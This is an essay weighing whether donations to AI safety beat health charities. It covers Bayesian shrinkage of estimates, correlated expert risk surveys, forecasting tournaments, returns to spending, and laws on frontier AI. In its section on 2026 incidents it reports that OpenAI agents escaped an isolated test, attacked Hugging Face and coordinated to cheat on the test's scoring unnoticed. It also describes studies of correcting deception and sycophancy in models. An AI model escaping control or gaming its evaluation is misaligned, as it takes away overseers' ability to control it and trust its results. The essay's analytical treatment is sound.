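Suppose a donor estimates that an AI safety programme is ten times as good as the best health charity. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, equally good is 0 and ten times as good is 1. The estimate combines three guesses, each probably within a factor of ten of the truth, so its standard error on this scale is 1.05. Before making the estimate, the donor expected such programmes to be about as good as the best charity, with a standard deviation of 0.5, or roughly a two-thirds chance that the programme was between a third as good and three times as good.

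The prior gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4, and the estimate gets a weight of 1/1.05² = 0.907. The final estimate is (4 × 0 + 0.907 × 1)/4.907 = 0.185, and 10 to the power of 0.185 is about 1.5. The donor should therefore estimate that the programme is about 1.5 times as good as the best charity, instead of ten times.

This 1.5 is a median, and the mean is about 2.6. Without the prior, the mean would be about 190, or 19 times the original estimate. The prior lowers the mean so much because it gives very little probability to the extreme cases that would otherwise supply most of the expected value.

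Donors need this correction even more when they compare many projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose 20 projects are all exactly as good as the best health charity, and a donor estimates each with a standard error of 1.05 orders of magnitude. The project with the highest estimate has an even chance of looking at least 80 times as good as it is. This effect is called the "optimizer's curse", and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) relates it to Karnofsky's argument.

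Karnofsky thinks the usual ways of being cautious are too weak. Some donors multiply a hopeful estimate by 10%, or assume a 99.99% chance that it is wrong, and still find that the project comes out ahead. He argues that the discount should grow with both the roughness of the estimate and its distance from the prior. If a claim's likely error is as large as the claim itself, then beyond a certain point a bigger claim should lower the final estimate, because the claim becomes less believable faster than its promised benefit grows.

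### The prior is also a judgement

Donors who follow this advice also have to guess the average impact of a comparison group. An AI safety programme could be compared with other safety programmes, with medical research, or with charities in general, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups. Karnofsky accepts that the choice of group is debatable. The beer website has a real average, but it still had to decide how many imaginary reviews to add. Karnofsky believes that it once added more, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

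The table shows how the donor's estimate of "ten times as good" changes under other priors. A standard deviation of 1 means a programme has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the centre, and a standard deviation of 2 means it has the same chance of being within a factor of 100.

| What the donor expected beforehand | Standard deviation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 2 |
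|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the best charity | 1.5 times as good | 3.0 times | 6.1 times |
| A tenth as good | 0.23 times | 0.89 times | 3.7 times |

Suppose a donor decides by the median estimate and starts out thinking that safety programmes are a tenth as good as the best health charity. That donor should fund the programme only if their prior is very wide, meaning that they are very unsure of their starting estimate. Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to claim to be that unsure, because everyone has some experience of how much their actions usually achieve. But experience of ordinary donations may be a poor guide to research on a technology that has never existed.

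David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, found a similar problem with health charities. He took an estimate that treating a parasitic disease could save a life for $100 and assumed that a charity achieving this was in the top 5%. A typical health charity would then save a life for $4,500 if the cost per life saved varies by a factor of up to 10,000 across most of these charities, but for $260 if it varies by a factor of up to ten.

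Other critics objected to the shape of the prior. Bell curves and lognormal distributions have thin tails, so they make extreme values very rare. Karnofsky used a bell curve for charities' impact in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from November 2011. Shulman replied that someone who believed in that curve could never accept that one charity was 100 times as good as another in the top 10%. Yet smallpox vaccination and Norman Borlaug's work on higher-yielding crops did far more good than typical projects. Ord thought that even a lognormal prior made such successes too unlikely.

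Shulman also argued that anyone with a thin-tailed prior would have to believe that humanity has no great future, since otherwise some cheap projects, such as tracking asteroids, would be immensely valuable. This objection is much weaker if only people alive today count, because no project can then save more than 8.2 billion lives.

Karnofsky answered that he had used the bell curve only to keep the illustration simple. He considered a lognormal prior quite defensible and thought his general conclusion would hold for many other distributions.

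In *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* (2025), Michael Dickens analysed cost-effectiveness estimates for 93 health programmes. The estimates fitted a power law, but they also fitted a lognormal distribution well, which has a thinner tail. Under the power law he fitted, programmes at least 100 times as cost-effective as a given level are only about 170 times as rare as programmes that reach that level. Errors in the estimates can make the tail look fatter than it is, and in Dickens's simulations, large errors could make such programmes look over 20 times as common as they were.

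A fat-tailed prior matters most when an estimate is both very high and fairly precise. Suppose careful research finds that a project is 100 times as good as the best charity, with a likely error of a factor of two. With the lognormal prior used above, the donor should shrink that estimate to about 30 times. If the prior's tails follow Dickens's power law instead, the figure is about 59 times.

The same change has less effect on the rough estimate of ten times. The median falls slightly, from 1.5 to about 1.3, while the mean rises from 2.6 to about 3.5. Supporters of AI safety can therefore reasonably reject Karnofsky's thin tails, but they still have to accept a large reduction in any figure made by multiplying three guesses.

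Karnofsky does not recommend calculating an exact prior. He thinks the accuracy people lose by leaving out what they cannot quantify usually outweighs the benefit of a formula that others can check. He would look for evidence from many angles, because several independent estimates that agree deserve much more trust than one. If four equally rough estimates with independent errors all put the programme at ten times as good as the best charity, the donor in the example should shrink that figure to three times, rather than the 1.5 times that a single estimate would justify.

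## Whether the risk estimates rest on independent evidence

Several well-known estimates of the risk from AI are close to 10%. Their agreement supports that figure only if the people who made the estimates were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Where the numbers came from

Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 10% in their calculation, and Lifland also started from that figure. Shulman and Thornley also cite Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% by 2070 and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The median researcher in that survey put a 5% probability on AI causing human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Jones cites the next survey in the series, from 2023.

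These calculations therefore depend heavily on two philosophers and one series of surveys, and these sources are connected. Ord published his estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), which discusses AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016. Ord and Carlsmith both build on earlier arguments by Bostrom and others about why a very capable AI might escape human control.

Later forecasters have often read the same work. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group whose members have strong records on other questions, reports that most of those who made its AI forecasts had at least read Carlsmith's report. Careful forecasters read the main arguments, and they are free to disagree with them. But if the report leaves out something important, many of these forecasters will probably overlook it too.

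Jones chose his 1% as a cautious starting point and did not take it from any of these sources. It therefore adds no evidence about the risk, though a cautious assumption can make a calculation more persuasive.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose n people estimate the same risk. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

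n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 20/12.4, or about 1.6.

The number is so small because people share part of their error, perhaps from a mistaken assumption in a report they have all read. With a correlation of 0.6, this shared part makes up 60% of the variance, which is the average squared error, and the other 40% is personal. Averaging 20 people's estimates divides the personal part by 20, leaving 2%, but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average therefore has 62% of one person's variance, so the 20 estimates are equivalent to 1/0.62, or about 1.6, independent ones. Asking more people would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

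Even a weak correlation between researchers' errors would make a large survey much less informative. If the correlation were 0.1, the average of 1,580 researchers' estimates would be about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones.

The 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for AI risk, because working out how wrong each person was would require knowing the true risk. Nor can anyone infer it from the spread of the answers, since a mistake that everyone shares moves all the answers together.

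The correlation matters for the donor who used Karnofsky's method and had four equally rough estimates that a safety programme was ten times as good as the best health charity. If the errors were independent, the donor should shrink that figure to three times. With a correlation of 0.6, the four estimates carry only as much information as 1.4 independent ones, so the donor should shrink it to about 1.8 times.

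*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives an extreme example of agreement that adds little evidence. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in the 2023 survey.

The models learned from much of the same writing, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or other experts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. But more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Kauk leaves open whether this reflects any real understanding of what the models can do.

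### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest results. It came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

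These figures cannot be used directly in the formula for expected lives saved. The question had no deadline, so the answers include catastrophes that would happen after everyone alive today had died. The question also included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

The median doubled in a year, from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers may not have changed their minds much. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when many choose either 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

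The wording of the question also affects the answer. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment was 5%. Some researchers were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one.

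In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi found other answers that are hard to reconcile. The researchers gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Zvi argues that such machines would already be vastly better.

Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. In one study, their median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but few have practice estimating the probability of events this rare.

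Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely but can't rule one out, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't reply. In 2024, 51% of the answers put the risk at 10% or more. If nobody who didn't reply agreed, the share among everyone invited would be about 5%. That is very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule it out.

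AI Impacts also thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. This could make the estimates too low or too high, depending on what those people believe.

Risk estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject put the risk at 50.5% on average before it began. They were answering a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey.

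In a smaller and more recent survey, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. These answers are less useful for a calculation because "very plausible" could mean 20% to one researcher and 80% to another.

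### Forecasters who disagree

Surveys record quick answers from people who may never have made a forecast before. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, gave people more time and more reason to think hard. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

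The table compares their median answers with those from AI Impacts' latest survey and from a panel that the institute questioned in 2026. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts on AI, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
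| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament experts on AI, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2024 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |

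The experts put the risk of extinction at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. To match the best health charities, $1 billion of safety work has to cut the risk by 0.0024 percentage points, which is about 1/160 of the superforecasters' estimate and 1/1,200 of the experts'. Both fractions are somewhat too low for a donor who counts only people alive today, since many of them will die before 2100 anyway.

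Neither group moved much towards the other during four months of discussion, despite prizes for persuasive arguments. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually interested in the subject.

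The institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. The experts did better on that question, but participants who were more accurate across all the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term danger. The results therefore do not settle which group to believe about extinction.

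In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about the risk from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a "concerned" group of experts, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed, and neither changed its estimate much.

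The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would do severe damage to humanity, such as extinction or a major fall in population. So they disagreed largely about how soon the danger would come. That difference is crucial for someone who counts only people alive today, though a longtermist might not find it very important.

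In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, experts gave higher risk estimates for rapid AI progress than for slow progress. They answered between 19 May and 10 June, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If it is rapid, the figures are 1% and 5%. Without assuming either speed, they are 0.3% and 2%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

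A 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of today's population means about 16 million expected deaths, compared with 164 million for a 2% chance of extinction. Using the panel's figure in the formula as if it referred to extinction could therefore overstate the benefit of safety work tenfold.

The panel adds less independent evidence than its size suggests, because its members may know the results of the earlier surveys and the tournament. The same is true of the language models that are the institute's newest source of forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that their forecasts for the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people are less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These forecasts are compatible with the panel's figures, while the models in Kauk's study answered AI Impacts' question and matched AI Impacts' median. The two questions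 differ in other ways, but one explanation is that models repeat the answers people have already given to each.

Language models can nevertheless be good forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. A donor needs conditional forecasts of the risk with and without a safety programme. Harford sees a different advantage in the new project. It also predicts smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, and we can observe those and learn from them.

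### When AGI will arrive is a separate question

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon is not by itself evidence of how dangerous it will be. Someone might expect AGI in 2027 and think it will be safe, or expect it in 2070 and think it will probably kill everyone.

Forecasts of the date also depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, the date was 2061. But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide.

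That gap greatly affects the benefits to people alive today. In the simplified population where everyone lives to exactly 80, today's people would lose an average of 25.6 years each in a catastrophe in 2042 but only 0.4 years in 2098. Preventing the earlier catastrophe would therefore save them 64 times as many years of life. The real difference is smaller, because a 50% date of 2098 leaves a good chance that AGI arrives much sooner.

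The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI around 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful tasks. The institute also asked when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, so its experts were predicting one another's opinions as well as the technology.

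Questions that ask experts to predict a panel's answers are easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an earlier report that gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest description of 2030. Someone could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of the others to say it had been rapid.

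### What the people giving estimates stand to gain

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work or have worked at AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its panel's figures with a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists others. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

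These people may know things that outsiders do not, because they see systems before release. But those who speak publicly are not a random sample of their colleagues. Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and safety team members were over-represented. Palisade also says the sample is unrepresentative.

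Researchers' beliefs also differ depending on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. The company researchers may have better information, or people who expect explosive progress may be more likely to join those companies.

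AI companies could also benefit from high estimates. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors, and strict safety rules could keep out smaller competitors. But warnings also make restrictions more likely, which could cost a company billions, and an employee who owns shares has a reason to understate the danger. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

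Because these interests bias the estimates both upward and downward, we can't correct the estimates by lowering them. We should give them less weight than estimates from equally well-informed people with nothing at stake. Some of this caution applies to Jones's evidence, since his list of experts who have warned of catastrophe includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also applies to estimates from safety researchers, whose field receives more money when people think the danger is high.

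### Evidence from the length of tasks

Observations of AI systems are less likely to share the errors of expert opinion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, though later estimates are closer to four months.

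The newest AI models are near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. METR would need longer tasks to tell whether the trend is continuing, speeding up or slowing down in later models.

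METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80% of the time, still has room to rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began forecasting it on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos.

The experts had again underestimated the pace of progress, and this should affect their estimates of the risk. Someone who shares the panel's views but becomes convinced that progress will be rapid would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 5%. But the time horizon measures how well a model handles long tasks, not whether it does what people want, and both a reliable assistant and a dangerous one would improve on that measure.

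### How much the incidents of 2026 should change an estimate

The best-known evidence about control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack as it happened, and that other companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

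To decide how much such an event should change an estimate, we can use a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should change nothing, because it was equally likely either way.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A government adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will lose control of a future AGI, or odds of 1 to 9. The adviser thinks an incident like the one in July had an 80% chance if developers will lose control. But test environments also fail for ordinary reasons, so the adviser gives it a 40% chance even if developers will keep control. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the odds double to 2 to 9 and the probability rises from 10% to about 18%.

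The July incident is strong evidence about capability, since hundreds of agents could not have coordinated an attack on a real company without considerable skill. It also shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for a while, which is moderate evidence that developers will have the same trouble with more capable systems. But investigators could still work out what the agents had done, which might be much harder with a superintelligence.

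The incident is only weak evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and cheating would be common whether AI eventually kills everyone or developers fix the problem. Extinction would also require a far more capable system that people failed to stop. If the adviser thinks that one loss of control in five would lead to extinction, and the July incident doesn't change that fraction, the adviser's probability of extinction rises from 2% to 3.6%.

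Repeated incidents may not each justify the same increase. Five independent incidents, each with a ratio of 2, would raise the adviser's 10% to 78%. But several companies may have made the same mistake in isolating their tests, or trained their models in similar ways. In that case, most of the evidence comes from the first incident, and the later ones add little.

Incidents can also make a catastrophe less likely by frightening people into taking precautions. Some forecasters on the institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The adviser could therefore conclude from what happened in July that AI is more dangerous than it seemed, yet raise the estimated probability of extinction by less than 1.6 points, or even lower it.

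The participants in the adversarial collaboration had considered similar evidence in advance. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two groups' risk estimates by only about one point on average. The July attack did not fully meet that description, so people who thought like the sceptics would probably still put the risk far below the concerned group's 20%.

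## Whether money and work reduce the risk

The incidents of 2026 may be a good reason to raise an estimate of the risk from AI, but they don't show that anyone can lower it. A programme that doesn't reduce the risk saves nobody, however high the risk is. The published calculations assume that spending lowers the risk, but none measures by how much.

### What the calculations assume

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, responded to Lifland's 2022 estimates with his own guesses. He thought $10 billion might cut existential risk by one percentage point, and the next point might cost $100 billion or more. The table compares his guesses with the assumptions behind the earlier calculations.

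| Source | Spending | Assumed cut in the risk | Percentage points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | A year's American GDP, on AI | From 1% to 0.75% | 0.00001 for the first $1 billion |
| Lewis | $1 billion a year, on all extinction risks | 1% of a 0.01% annual risk | About 0.0001 |
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion, on pandemics, nuclear war and AI | 0.1 points | 0.00025 |
| Lifland | $3 billion over 30 years, on AI | 1% of a 10% risk | 0.033 |
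| Todd | The first $10 billion, on existential risk | 1 point | 0.1 |
| Todd | The next $100 billion or more | 1 point | 0.01 or less |

A donation must reduce the risk by 0.0024 points per $1 billion to match the best health charities. Lifland's and Todd's figures are above that, and the others are below it. Todd's first figure is about 10,000 times Jones's. The sources cover different dangers and periods, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

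Some of the assumptions were first made about a different danger. Lewis took his from a paper on biosecurity and applied it to extinction from any cause. When he wrote *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland knew of no estimate for nuclear war, so he assumed money would reduce that risk as easily as it would reduce pandemic risk.

In Jones's random runs, spending a year's GDP eliminates anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk, and the removable share varies just as widely. Those ranges include almost every possible value, so they reflect ignorance about how well safety spending works.

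### Diminishing returns

At 82 million expected lives saved for each percentage point of risk reduction, Todd's first point costs about $120 a life and his second about $1,200. Both are cheaper than a health charity that saves a life for $5,000. If a third point cost ten times as much as the second, it would cost $12,000 a life, and the health charity would be better value.

Todd expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the following decades. He guessed that a donation on top of this spending would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. He concluded that a donor who counts only people alive today could easily do better with malaria nets, even though the American government should spend far more on reducing the risk. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about $33 trillion to Americans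 before discounting, which would justify government spending well beyond the point where the donor should stop.

A common way to model this is to assume that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. Returns are then logarithmic:

cut in risk = k × ln(new total spending ÷ old total spending)

effect of the next dollar = k ÷ total spending so far

The constant k sets how much risk each doubling of total spending removes. The second formula is the slope of the first, so when spending has grown tenfold, the next dollar removes a tenth as much risk.

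Todd's guesses roughly fit this curve if each tenfold increase in spending removes one percentage point of risk, which makes k about 0.43. Another $1 billion would then cut the risk by about 0.04 points after the first $10 billion, and by about 0.004 points after $100 billion. The donor should switch to health charities once total spending reaches about $180 billion, when another $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.0024 points.

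The shape of the returns curve is also a guess. Todd's best guess was logarithmic returns from the start, or perhaps slightly increasing returns for the first $100 million or the first 100 people. Lifland doubted that AI safety had obvious easy wins to begin with, because researchers had not yet agreed on how to approach the problem.

### Where current spending falls on the curve

Donors are increasing their spending quickly. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

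Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a charity funding platform, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice because one funder gives through another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, is listed at $250 million but had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November.

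These sums make some older comparisons out of date. Impatient_Longtermist put worldwide safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed. The post's lower target for the United States, 1% of GDP or about $290 billion a year, is roughly 160 times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026, compared with the factor of 3,000 in the post.

The public programmes in Manifund's digest are much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, part of which comes from companies and foundations. An American programme offers university teams about $1.5 million each. The chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years. AI companies also pay their own safety teams. There is no reliable public total, but their spending could be larger than everything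 donors give.

If the field has spent $3 billion so far, leaving out the companies' own teams, then for another $1 billion to match the health charities, each doubling of total spending must cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. If company spending brings the total to $10 billion, each doubling must cut it by 0.017 points. The University of Pennsylvania student assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk. On that assumption, the extra $1 billion would match the charities if the risk is at least 0.1% with $3 billion already spent, or at least 0.34% with $10 billion. Both thresholds are low, but they depend on the 5% figure, which was only a guess.

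The curve also assumes money turns into work at a steady rate. Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its work is staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. If so, an extra skilled worker may add more than the curve implies, and an extra dollar may add less. But the foundation also says a dollar today is worth more than one in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It also expects more donors. If they raised total spending from $3 billion to $30 billion, an extra dollar would do a tenth as much good as it does now.

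Some donors may be able to do better than the average. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, from October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could usually offer outside donors options two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI grants its main funder makes. Some organisations are a poor fit for that funder, so their good projects may lack funding. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it wrote this. Even a project five times as cost-effective as those grants could still be less cost-effective than malaria nets.

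### An experiment that measured an effect

Researchers can measure whether safety work changes how current AI systems behave. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from a research programme at Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could do such work themselves.

The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five public tests. It could then try again.

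A method's score was the share of the safety gap it closed. If a model behaves well 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Across the ten faults, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

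Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method scored only 20% higher than the best human proposal. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities.

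The comparison is better evidence about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. If a problem has a good automatic test, safety researchers may therefore soon be able to try far more solutions for the same money.

In a more ambitious trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents picked the winning method using the same simulated conversations that produced the 65%, so some of that score may be luck.

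This evidence shows that training can make specific kinds of bad behaviour less common in tests. But companies have commercial reasons to fix many of these faults anyway, and Anthropic could pay for the work itself. A donor may add more by funding public tests, because the agents cannot make progress on a fault that nobody can score.

The result also doesn't show how much safer a superintelligence would be. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. They warn that the results may not carry over to problems that people cannot easily grade, or to faults too rare or new to have a test. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already understand well.

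To estimate lives saved from this result, a donor has to guess several other numbers. Suppose the risk is 10%, a fifth of it comes from faults like these, the new methods would halve that part, and there is a 1% chance that companies would have failed to find equally good methods without the donor's money. The donation then reduces the risk by 10% × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.01 percentage points. At most, the experiment helps estimate how much the new methods would reduce these faults, and only for much weaker systems.

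### Laws on frontier AI

People in policy can point to new laws as evidence that their work has an effect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the state, and large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who warn about such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which puts similar duties on developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

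Several leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily, so part of what the Californian law requires would have happened anyway. The law mainly adds fines for companies that break their own plans and a duty to report incidents. A company can still weaken its plan if it publishes and explains the change. Campaigners also can't claim all the credit for the law, because legislators might have passed some version of a transparency law without them after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

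The law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A reporting law mainly helps governments learn from accidents, so one attack does not show that it has failed. But no one has measured how many incidents it has prevented or how it affects the risk of extinction.

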